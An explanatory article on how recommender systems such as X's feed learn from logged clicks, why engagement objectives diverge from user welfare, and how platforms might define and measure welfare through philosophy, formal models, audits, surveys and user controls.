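# Encoding user welfare in recommender objectives

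## How recommender systems learn from clicks

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts in a social media feed, videos on a streaming service, products in a shop or exercises in a learning app. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) contrasts recommenders with search engines, which need a query. A recommender often has no query, so most systems rely on logged behaviour, the stored record of what a service showed people and what they clicked, watched, bought or skipped. These records are plentiful and cheap to collect, but they don't directly measure user welfare, meaning how much good a recommendation did the user. User welfare also has several competing definitions.

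### One session on X

X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its For You feed, so outsiders can follow a session from start to finish. According to documentation that X (2026) released in May, when a user opens the app, the system first gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers. A retrieval model finds the strangers' posts by comparing a numerical summary of the user with one of each post. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) counted about 1,700 candidate posts per request in an older version of the code. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from authors the user has blocked.

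Next, a neural network uses the user's recent history to estimate the probability of various responses to each remaining post, such as a like, reply, repost, share, block or report. A value model, the formula that turns several predictions into one ranking score, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the August 2026 code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply therefore gets 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 from those two terms. Unwelcome responses, such as blocks and reports, have negative weights. After a few adjustments, such as reducing the second post by the same author to 62.5% of its score, the system picks 50 posts, drops any that fail a final visibility check, and displays 35.

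The user scrolls, likes one post, lingers on another and ignores the rest. The system adds those actions to the history that the model uses at the next request. Live platforms also use such records to train later versions of the model.

Published code does not prove what a platform actually runs. In the version that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all 30 ranking weights defaulted to zero and the real values were missing, so outsiders could not tell which behaviours the system rewarded.

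### Predicting the next click

The model learns the probabilities by training on the log. In the research literature, the task is usually next-item prediction, where the model uses the items a user has chosen so far to predict the next one. This is an imitation objective because it rewards the model for matching recorded behaviour.

The model assigns every item i in the catalogue a raw score z_i. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

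p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is −ln(p_y), where p_y is the probability the model gave to y, the item the user chose next. The loss is zero when p_y is one and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Sequential Recommendations with Sparse Prior-Regularized Objective* (2026) describes this as the standard objective for such models.

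Suppose a video service has five items, and the model predicts that a user will play a prank clip with probability 0.40, a live-streamed quarrel with 0.25, a news summary with 0.20, a guitar lesson with 0.10 and a documentary with 0.05. The user plays the news summary, so the loss is −ln(0.20), about 1.61. The gradient of the loss with respect to each item's score is the item's predicted probability, minus one if the user played it. That gives −0.80 for the news summary and +0.40 for the prank clip. Training moves scores against the gradient, so the news summary's score rises and the other four fall, with the prank clip's falling the most. The guitar lesson's score falls even if the user never saw it on the screen.

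With millions of items, the sum in the softmax requires too much computation. *Barlow Twins for Sequential Recommendation* (2025) describes the common solution of summing over only the true item and a sample of the others.

To test a model, researchers hide part of the log. *ORBIT* (2025), a public benchmark, uses the common leave-one-out split, in which each user's last item is the test, the second-last is used for tuning, and the rest are training data. The two most common metrics are the hit ratio at K (HR@K) and normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG@K). HR@K is the share of users whose hidden item appears among the model's top K. NDCG@K also takes the item's position into account. For one hidden item per user, *Scalable Sequential Recommendation under Latency and Memory Constraints* (2026) gives it as 1 / log₂(1 + rank) if the item makes the top K and zero otherwise, averaged over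 users. In the example, the news summary ranked third, so HR@1 is 0, HR@3 is 1, and NDCG@3 is 1 / log₂(4) = 0.5. NDCG@3 would be 0.63 if it had ranked second and 1 if it had ranked first.

High scores on these metrics can overstate how well a model recommends. Many papers rank the hidden item against only 99 randomly drawn others, as *When Semantics Fall Short* (2026) does for efficiency, and beating 99 random items is far easier than beating a whole catalogue. *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns* (2025) points out that both metrics also ignore items in the list that the user disliked, which bears more directly on welfare. Two models that rank the news summary third get the same score, even if one of them ranks two videos the user would have hated above it.

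### Three goals, three different videos

"Giving users what they want" can refer to at least three goals for a recommender. We can use the same five videos to distinguish them. The minutes and value points below are invented, and the value points represent how good a video is for this user, on whatever definition one prefers. For simplicity, we assume the probability of a play stays the same when the service recommends a video on its own.

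| Video | Probability of a play | Minutes if played | Expected minutes | Value if played | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank clip | 0.40 | 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Streamed quarrel | 0.25 | 20 | 5.0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| News summary | 0.20 | 5 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Guitar lesson | 0.10 | 15 | 1.5 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Documentary | 0.05 | 40 | 2.0 | 10 | 0.50 |

If the service has one slot to fill, a system that imitates logged behaviour picks the prank clip, because that is the clip the user is most likely to click next. A system that maximises engagement, measured here in minutes watched, picks the quarrel. One that maximises user welfare picks the guitar lesson, even though the user will play it only one time in ten.

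The first two goals are easy to confuse because real systems contain both. On X, the neural network imitates users by predicting what they will do. The value model is a formula that then determines which of the predicted actions are worth having. A designer can therefore change the aim of the whole system without changing the network, provided there is a prediction of the right thing to put into the formula. When the aim is user welfare, the hard part is getting such a prediction.

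Engagement can also be measured in different ways. If the system counts plays instead of minutes, the prank clip gets the slot again. In 2012, YouTube moved from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that clicks fell at first, but retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, rose in the long run. The paper also explains why platforms keep engagement ranking. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively over three months. These figures are strong evidence that engagement ranking holds attention but weak evidence about welfare, since people also spend time on things they would rather not have seen.

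### Exposure bias and the feedback loop

Users can only click on what the service shows them. If last year's system never showed the guitar lesson, the log contains no plays of it, and a model trained on that log learns to give it a low probability, however much the user would have enjoyed it. This is called exposure bias, and collecting more of the same data does not correct it.

The bias carries over into evaluation. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) points out that the clicks hidden from a model to test it come from people who were already responding to some system's suggestions, so the test favours models that resemble that system. Its example is MovieLens, a research website that recommends films by collaborative filtering, which finds patterns across many users' histories. Researchers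 widely use MovieLens data for testing, and collaborative filtering will probably do well on it just because the site itself uses that technique.

Even simple facts about the catalogue become hard to infer from a log. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the relation between engagement and quality. When a feed ranks posts on both, it shows an unengaging post only if its quality is high, and a low-quality post only if it is engaging. The two can therefore appear negatively correlated among the displayed posts even when they are unrelated across the whole catalogue.

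Retraining turns the bias into a feedback loop, because recommendations shape the clicks that train the next recommender. Platforms rarely let outsiders observe this over years, so much of the evidence comes from simulation. Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users, each of whom chose one item per round based on personal taste and the item's place in the list. Because the researchers had set the tastes themselves, they could calculate how much each user gained and compare the result with that of an ideal recommender with access to the true tastes. They measured the similarity between two users as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen.

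When each algorithm was trained only once, users became slightly more alike, then drifted back to the level seen under the ideal recommender. With retraining every round, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the excess kept growing with no matching gain in utility. The users who gained least were generally those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. Users' tastes never change in this simulation, so it can't show whether recommenders alter what people want.

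In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of user choices, starting from real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening. They retrained eight algorithms monthly and varied the share of choices that users took from the recommendations, from none to all. On the Amazon data, going from none to all more than doubled the average similarity between users for three of the algorithms. On Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15%, and one algorithm slightly reduced similarity. The effect of recommendations on similarity therefore depends heavily on the algorithm and the catalogue.

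The same study found that each user's consumption became less diverse month by month, which Barlacchi and colleagues attribute to the loop. That inference is weaker, because the decline followed much the same path at every level of reliance on recommendations, including zero. When the simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options were generally popular items and another 40% came from their own past choices. This rule could narrow consumption even without a recommender.

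### Four levels at which a metric can be an objective

The claim that a platform "maximises" something is also ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels, which differ in who uses the metric and over what period.

| Level | Use | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Target for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking content |
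| Holdout goal | Team target over 6–12 months, measured against a holdout group, users who stay on the old system | Change in views, daily users or quality |
| Launch criterion | Decision to release a feature, after a test of 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Term in the value model | Rank of one item for one user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

Evaluations at different levels can favour opposite decisions. Facebook once removed some quality terms from the value model for a random group of users, mainly terms that demoted clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month these users were more active on most measures, with about 0.4% more views, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A short launch test would therefore have favoured a change that reduced activity in the long run. The distinction between levels matters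 just as much for welfare, because a company can track a yearly wellbeing survey as a goal while still basing its launch decisions and value model on clicks.

Most value models cover only the user's next few actions, whereas company goals concern months or years. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system to pursue longer-term results. The *state* is the information the system has at a given moment, such as the user's history and the time of day. The *action* is the item or list it displays. The *reward* is a number it receives afterwards, and the *policy* is the rule that chooses an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A guitar lesson that brings little reward tonight can still be the better choice if it brings the user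 back for a second one. The resulting policy depends on what the reward measures, and Chaney and colleagues note that companies usually use click-through rate or revenue.

### The call to move beyond engagement

Modern recommenders grew out of the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s. For a time, the field judged systems mainly by how well they predicted users' explicit ratings. The Netflix Prize, a public contest that began in 2006, scored entries on how accurately they predicted users' star ratings of films. Attention later shifted to ranking and to users' behaviour. In 2016, Instagram and Twitter both moved from chronological feeds to feeds ranked by predicted engagement.

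People inside the technology world soon objected. In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that the big platforms optimised metrics "only weakly correlated with what users care about". They wanted recommenders to serve what users would choose with more information and more time to think. They also blamed recommenders for addiction and political radicalisation, but in a note added in 2021 they conceded that the evidence for such concrete harms was weak.

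In 2022, Stray and colleagues, a group that included researchers from universities, Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, framed the choice of objective as a design problem. A list of harms to avoid does not specify what a system should select, so anyone who rejects engagement has to name another objective. The 2024 paper by Cunningham and colleagues came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven reported already using surveys about individual items, which ask, for example, whether a post was worth the user's time. Multiple platforms had also built models to predict the answers.

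## Deciding what counts as user welfare

Designers can soon check a click prediction against a log, but they can't tell from the log whether a recommendation was good for the user. They therefore have to choose a definition of welfare before they can measure or predict it, and the choice matters most where the definitions conflict. Suppose a user opens a video app at ten in the evening to relax for a few minutes, watches clips until midnight, and goes to bed wishing she had stopped much sooner.

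### Four definitions and one long evening

Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit, who in 1984 sorted theories of welfare into three families. According to *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, hedonistic theories hold that the best life for someone is the happiest, desire theories hold that it is the one that best fulfils their desires, and objective list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people in themselves. For recommenders, it helps to divide desire theories in two, because people's clicks can suggest different desires from their considered judgements.

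On the revealed-preference view, choices show what a person wants, and she is better off when she gets it. By this standard, the user who chose another clip dozens of times had a good evening, and her regret doesn't count. The view comes from economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, economists came to treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from choices, because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people. A platform that ranks by engagement also treats users' choices as evidence of their welfare.

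A second kind of desire theory gives priority to reflective preferences, the desires a person endorses when she thinks them over. By that standard, the first few minutes were good and most of the rest was a loss. Parfit shows why one might want this priority with the example of a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy. If welfare were simply the number of satisfied desires, becoming addicted would make a person better off. Some theorists go further and count what a person would want with full information. The encyclopedia's example is an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to remain a monk, with no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. Recommender users are often in a similar position, since they can't ask for kinds of video they have never come across.

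Hedonism counts only how the time felt, which Jeremy Bentham measured by the intensity and duration of pleasure and pain. On this view, neither the log nor the regret is enough to determine whether the evening was good for the user. It probably was if the clips amused her for two hours and the regret lasted five minutes, but not if she scrolled joylessly and then slept badly. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives without their knowing that none of it was real. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels.

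An objective list might include knowledge, friendship and achievement, whether or not the user asks for them. Two hours of clips would usually score badly, largely because of what they displaced, but two hours of good documentaries might score well even if she regretted them just as much. Of the definitions, this one most directly supports recommending a guitar lesson to someone who would rather watch a quarrel. The difficulty is that somebody has to write the list. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that every theory of welfare rests on reflective judgement, including hedonism and desire theories. That is fair as philosophy, but a company that imposes its list on a hundred million people needs a better justification.

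### Sen's critique of revealed preference

The economist Amartya Sen made the classic case against the first definition in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". He complained that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done, and describe what she actually does (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). Someone with no use for these distinctions, he wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) finds that Sen mainly treats preference either as a ranking by expected benefit to oneself or as a ranking that represents choices. Revealed preference can define welfare only if these two rankings coincide, which they do not in the case of the long evening.

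Sen proposed that people also rank their own preference rankings, an idea that *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) describes as a second-order preference ordering. At midnight, the user has one ranking that puts the next clip above sleep and another that puts sleep first, and she would rather follow the second.

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies the critique to recommenders. Someone scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more. The second video may only have caught his eye, and he might have been as happy with the first, or happier, or he might think both a waste of time. He may have been hate-watching, or his spouse may have started talking to him. The log entry is identical in every case. More data of the same sort would rule out interruption by a spouse, since that wouldn't happen during every video of one kind, but it would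 not separate enjoyment from a compulsion the viewer dislikes.

The imitation objective may even make matters worse. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and more consistent across people. A system trained to predict accurately will then learn those reactions best. Lerman offers this as a theoretical framework and does not test it directly, but it gives a reason to expect the error to consistently favour fast reactions over considered judgements.

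Choices are still evidence of welfare, but inferring welfare from them requires a model of how people choose.

### Two decision-makers in one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that tries to maximise user welfare, so any failure comes from misunderstanding its users rather than from greed.

The user watches a stream of items and contains two decision-makers. The impulsive one, "system 1", reacts to the item on the screen. The reflective one, "system 2", looks ahead, and it decides whether to open the app at all. After each item the impulsive side gets the first move. If the item appealed to it, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. Three quantities govern what happens:

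- p is the probability that an item triggers the impulse to watch another. Kleinberg and his co-authors call it "moreishness", as with crisps.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side is still interested. Once its interest ends, it gets nothing from further items.
- v/W is the average value of an item to the reflective side while interest lasts (v), relative to the value of what the user would otherwise do with the time (W).

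A session then has two phases. While the interest lasts, the user watches 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that only impulse keeps her there, for p/(1 − p) further items on average, and each costs her W because she could be doing something else. Adding the phases gives

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If expected welfare is negative, the reflective side never opens the app and both quantities are zero.

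The two formulas differ in the sign of the term with p. Making items more moreish lengthens the session but lowers welfare, while a higher q lengthens the session and raises welfare, as long as v exceeds W. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell whether a longer session came from more moreish items or a higher q.

For the long evening, suppose each clip lasts three minutes, W is 1 and v is 2, so a clip she is interested in brings a net gain of 1.

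| Feed | p | q | Expected clips | Minutes | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.95 | 20 + 1 = 21 | 63 | 20 − 1 = 19 |
| More moreish | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20 + 19 = 39 | 117 | 20 − 19 = 1 |
| More lastingly interesting | 0.50 | 0.974 | 38 + 1 = 39 | 117 | 38 − 1 = 37 |
| More moreish still | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 (−4 if she came) |

Both changes to the original feed lengthen the session to nearly two hours, but one removes almost all of the session's value while the other nearly doubles it. On the moreish feed, the user spends about half the evening watching clips after she has lost interest, much like the case we began with.

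The last row shows what Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when a platform can vary only p, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with exactly zero welfare. In the example, that setting is p = 20/21, where she watches 40 clips, or two hours. An engineer who made the feed more moreish in small steps would see engagement keep rising until the user abruptly left.

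Removing all moreish content would be a mistake, because the clips that are hardest to stop watching are often also better. Suppose v = 1.9 + 0.2p and q stays at 0.95. Welfare is then 18 when p is 0, rises to 19 when p is 0.5, and falls to about 3 when p is 0.95. The paper gives the analogy of a party host who keeps refilling bowls. Refilling the salad is fine and refilling the crisps may not be, but serving no crisps at all is also wrong.

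Some assumptions limit how far the model applies. It assumes that items are independent draws from a fixed pool, that watching does not form a habit, and that the reflective side correctly predicts how long the impulsive side will keep watching. A user who expects to watch for a few minutes each night, but always watches for longer, could keep returning to a feed that makes her worse off. The model also treats the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones, so it cannot help us choose between definitions of welfare. A hedonist would count enjoyment from impulsive watching as part of welfare, but the model's welfare formula gives it no weight.

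### Lost welfare without lapses of self-control

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows that engagement and welfare can diverge even when users always pick what is best for them, so the problem is not limited to compulsive content.

In the main model, a platform shows two items per round, and the user takes whichever she values more, or neither. Popular items have the same positive average value for everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small share p of users (unrelated to the p above) and −1 to the rest, so their average value is zero. If p is 1%, one user in a hundred values niche items at 99. Random noise makes choices vary from round to round. Engagement is the discounted number of rounds in which the user takes something, and utility is the discounted value of what she takes.

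When p is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item. The engagement measure scores a round as one whether the user mildly likes an item or loves it, so finding the rare enthusiast adds almost nothing to the total. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts with one popular and one niche item and switches to two popular ones once the user's choices suggest she is no enthusiast. With popular items worth 1, an ordinary user takes something from two popular items 84% of the time and from the mixed pair 76% of the time. For a platform that counts only the current round, the second policy therefore lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3%. For a patient platform with a discount factor of 0.99, the engagement loss shrinks to 0.12% and the utility gain grows to 53.4%, because the experiment is short and its benefits last.

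These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not estimates for any real service. As p approaches zero, the entire average gain goes to a vanishingly small group who benefit enormously, while everyone else loses a little in the early rounds. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one adds up welfare across users, which none of the four definitions specifies. Simulations with other distributions of niche value produced the same conflict when few users liked niche items. The model leaves out boredom, changing tastes and inner conflict. One modest practical lesson is that a platform that can show several items at once can often look for users' hidden interests with little loss to users and without measuring welfare.

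### What users say they want to see

Both models assume a gap between engagement and welfare. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for one on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users through an online work platform. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. They judged the emotions in each tweet, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported how they now felt about their own political side and the opposing side (the "out-group").

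The table shows the algorithm's effect relative to the chronological list, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to an out-group in the tweet | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the out-group | not asked | −0.17 |
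| Reader's feeling about their own side | not asked | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The last row matters most for choosing a definition. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so the audit does not show that engagement ranking generally gives people what they don't want. The conflict is in political tweets, where the algorithm chose ones that readers wanted less. Readers also felt a little happier after the algorithm's tweets (+0.12), as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious, so even a hedonist would have to weigh these effects against each other.

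Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by stated preference, scoring "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the top ten. Compared with the algorithm's lists, these lists contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and out-group hostility, and more happiness. But partisanship fell mostly because the re-ranking removed tweets by the other side, and hostility fell mostly because it removed attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this imbalance. The re-ranking was exploratory and drew on a small pool, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get a different result. The audit also captured only single moments, and its participants were younger and more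 often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

A newer audit suggests that some kinds of engagement are better guides than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and used a language model to label the values in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted among those posts correlated negatively with users' own values (−0.15). This correlation was clearly negative for Democrats (−0.23) and slightly negative for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication it was mildly positive for Republicans.

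People's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, but their replies did not, perhaps because people reply to argue. This is a problem for a formula like X's. Epstein and colleagues note that, in code published in 2023, X weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The evidence on individual engagement is limited, covering 961 actions by 149 people, and the researchers present the link between replies and the mismatch as a hypothesis.

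### Asking young adults to design a feed

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examined how people make sense of that gap. Americans aged 18 to 24 first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight comparable posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but engaged with them no more.

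The researchers interviewed 20 participants who had engaged with low-quality news while giving it at most one coin. They excluded the four people who showed no such gap, so the study can't show how common the gap is. Each participant chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative) and arranged posts from a pool of 15 into an ideal feed for that person. These feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly shuffled ones did. They put more trustworthy sources at the top and had about as much political variety as the engagement ranking.

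The last finding seems to conflict with Milli's, where stated preferences reduced the share of posts from the other political side. This is probably because the Twitter users said what they themselves wanted to see, whereas these participants decided what would be good for somebody else. One liberal participant made a point of not excluding posts just because the source was conservative. People may support a balanced mix of news in principle but still reject the individual posts that would provide it.

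Four of the 20 produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning that a company wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which outlets were reliable. Informed versions of desire theory address this problem, in which people lack the knowledge to choose what would give them what they want.

### The paternalism objection

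Any definition of welfare that overrides clicks invites the complaint that engineers are deciding how other people should live. One of Kim's interviewees thought users, not a feed, should discern "what's right or wrong". The complaint is strongest against an objective-list definition, under which something can be good for a user who neither wants nor enjoys it.

Philosophers have two ways to make the list less paternalistic. A hybrid theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, counts knowledge or friendship as a benefit only when the person also enjoys or wants it. Alternatively, autonomy can go on the list, so that overriding someone's choices itself counts as a harm. The encyclopedia also notes that a theory of what is good for people does not license anyone to force it on them. This last point helps a recommender less than a government, because a government can leave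 people alone, while a feed has to put something first. Ranking by clicks already favors a user's impulses over what she would prefer on reflection.

A more direct reply is to make users' own reflective judgement the standard. In *Long-Term User Value* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, says platforms should serve users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences" and leaves each platform to work out how. On this view, a feed that lets our user stop at half past ten is following her judgement rather than an engineer's. There is some evidence that people want such help. Brown cites a 2022 experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered people screen-time limits that they couldn't easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them to the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by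 22 minutes a day.

Others would let users decide, through settings, a choice of ranking algorithms, or "middleware", independent services that re-rank a platform's feed. A university consortium or a church, for example, could offer its own filter. The Knight-Georgetown Institute treats settings as the most robust evidence of long-term value where they exist, but concedes that only a fraction of users change them. Someone therefore still has to choose the default for everyone else.

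The institute suggests that platforms could set defaults by convening small groups of users to deliberate intensively, then applying the results to everyone. Such a panel has a better claim to write an objective list than a product team does. Some paternalism remains, because most users did not take part, and panel members who have spent days on the subject no longer think like typical users. The case for a panel is strongest on questions that individuals can't settle alone, such as how much hostility a shared feed should carry.

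### Can reflective judgement bear the weight?

Most of these replies rely on what users say when they reflect, but Milli's re-ranking suggests that such statements can carry political bias, and that people favour their in-group on reflection as much as by reflex. What users say can also be unstable. One of Kim's participants said of news readers that "some days they might be feeling liberal, other days something else", and another doubted that many users have strong preferences at all. Brown notes that people sometimes construct a preference only when asked for one, so asking can influence what they say.

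Users may also state preferences without much reflection. A user might tap "not interested" while waiting for a bus, and the regret she reports at midnight may come as much from tiredness as from judgement. What she says about the evening a day later, or when she plans her week, deserves more weight, particularly if it stays the same over several weeks.

Recommending only what people ask for would also deprive them of discoveries. Brown recounts the experience of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after streaming services kept suggesting series and playlists with bisexual themes. She would probably not have requested them, so a recommender that followed only stated wishes would have withheld them, for the same reason that the monastery kept the orphan from gardening.

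These weaknesses are reasons not to define welfare by any single user statement, but they do not justify defining it by clicks, which are also unstable and biased and involve no reflection. A defensible target is what users would endorse on informed reflection, with their statements as fallible evidence of it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute ranks this evidence in a way that fits the target, putting settings first, followed by the accounts people choose to follow, surveys, and predictions based on other users' answers. It also recommends external surveys of regret and lost self-control as a check. If a meaningful number of users wish they had stopped earlier, the platform is failing them by the users' own standard, however carefully it chose its objective.

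## Measuring welfare with surveys, controls and experiments

To optimize for what users would endorse on reflection, a platform has to find out what they think. It could ask the user who watched clips until midnight whether one clip was worth her time, give her a button for fewer clips like it, or ask her the next day how the evening went. It could also ask her once a month how satisfied she is with her life, or pay her to stay away and see whether she feels better. Measurements about a single clip are the easiest to use in ranking. Broader measurements better reflect her overall welfare but give little guidance on which clip to show next.

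### Questions about a single item

A platform typically shows an item-level survey after a small random sample of views. Facebook has asked users "Is this post worth your time?" and "Do you want to see more or less posts like this in Feed?", and YouTube has asked "What did you think of this video?" Cunningham and colleagues consider random sampling an advantage because a small minority of users often produces most of the likes and comments. The answers can also clear up some ambiguity in the log, such as whether someone who liked a picture of a singer cared about the singer or the dress. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) also treats a completed survey in the feed as a clearer sign of preference than a like or a click.

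The main drawback of surveys is that they interrupt people, so platforms ask rarely and need models to predict the missing answers. Few people respond, and their answers may be unrepresentative even if the platform chooses whom to ask at random. Suppose half the viewers of a clip liked it. If 10% of those who liked it answer the survey, compared with 5% of the rest, two-thirds of the answers will be favourable.

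Answers also cluster at the top of the scale. Staff from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they struggled to get anything except 4 or 5 on five-point scales. A passable news summary and an excellent guitar lesson can both be "worth your time", so that wording does not distinguish between them. One YouTube survey therefore offered mostly positive options: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

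Small changes in wording also matter. Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that "Does this post make you angry?" often gets different answers from a question about whether the post would anger people in general. Researchers have long used the indirect form because people are reluctant to admit things about themselves, but it requires respondents to guess about strangers. Choosing the wording also partly means choosing a definition of welfare. A question about enjoyment suits a hedonistic definition, while asking whether something was "worth your time" invites a more reflective judgement. In 2020, Facebook asked "Is this kind of post good for the world?", which goes beyond the user's own welfare.

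A survey question is valid if its answers track what the researchers want to measure. In 2019 Facebook asked users "Was the comment above high or low quality?" and found that comments rated highly scored lower on measures of bullying and incivility and were more likely to attract "love" reactions, which supports the question's validity. Such correlations are much weaker evidence if a company chose the wording because it produced them. Former employees say that Facebook chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company could use the same method to find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change.

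Even a perfect item-level survey would not detect the problem with the long evening, because each clip might have been worth three minutes even though 39 of them together were not worth the lost sleep.

### User controls and the power of defaults

User controls let people change what they see, for example by muting a word, blocking an account, tapping "see less like this" or choosing a chronological feed. They are always available and each response costs the platform little, but people choose whether to use them, so the responses may not represent all users.

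Most platforms at the workshop behind Cunningham's paper reported that at most a few percent of users actively use ranking controls other than following accounts. Researchers estimated in 2022 that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of the algorithmic feed.

The best illustration comes from an internal Meta document from 2021, made public in a later court case. When people had to opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72% did so. When hidden counts were the default, 35% kept them hidden. If the two groups were comparable, fewer than 1% of users cared enough to hide the counts themselves, 65% cared enough to bring them back, and about a third kept whatever Meta had chosen. Neither figure therefore shows how many users preferred to hide like counts.

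Effort explains some of the inertia. Other Meta documents reported that young users found it "overwhelming to try and change their notification settings". *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of teenagers' privacy and safety settings, describes how Instagram placed account deletion inside a separate Accounts Center and prominently displayed temporary deactivation on the way there. One participant trying to delete an account paused over the difference and at first considered deactivating instead. Prompts and easier access can increase the use of controls, and one platform at the workshop had raised it by as much as ten times.

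Rare signals can still be useful. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when it used signals such as the "X" in the corner of a post to predict dislike, answers to the "worth your time" survey improved by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. However, some users report or block posts to push them down for everyone else.

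In 2026 Meta expanded the controls that let users adjust their recommendations by topic and in plain language. *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a tool that shows users a list of topics inferred from their activity, which they can edit. Instagram began testing it in Reels in October 2025 and extended it to the Explore page in April and the main feed in June. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October Facebook added a chatbot prompt where users can describe what they want in their own words. For example, a user who regrets how she spends her evenings could ask for guitar lessons and fewer quarrels. Facebook also began asking follow-up questions when someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested".

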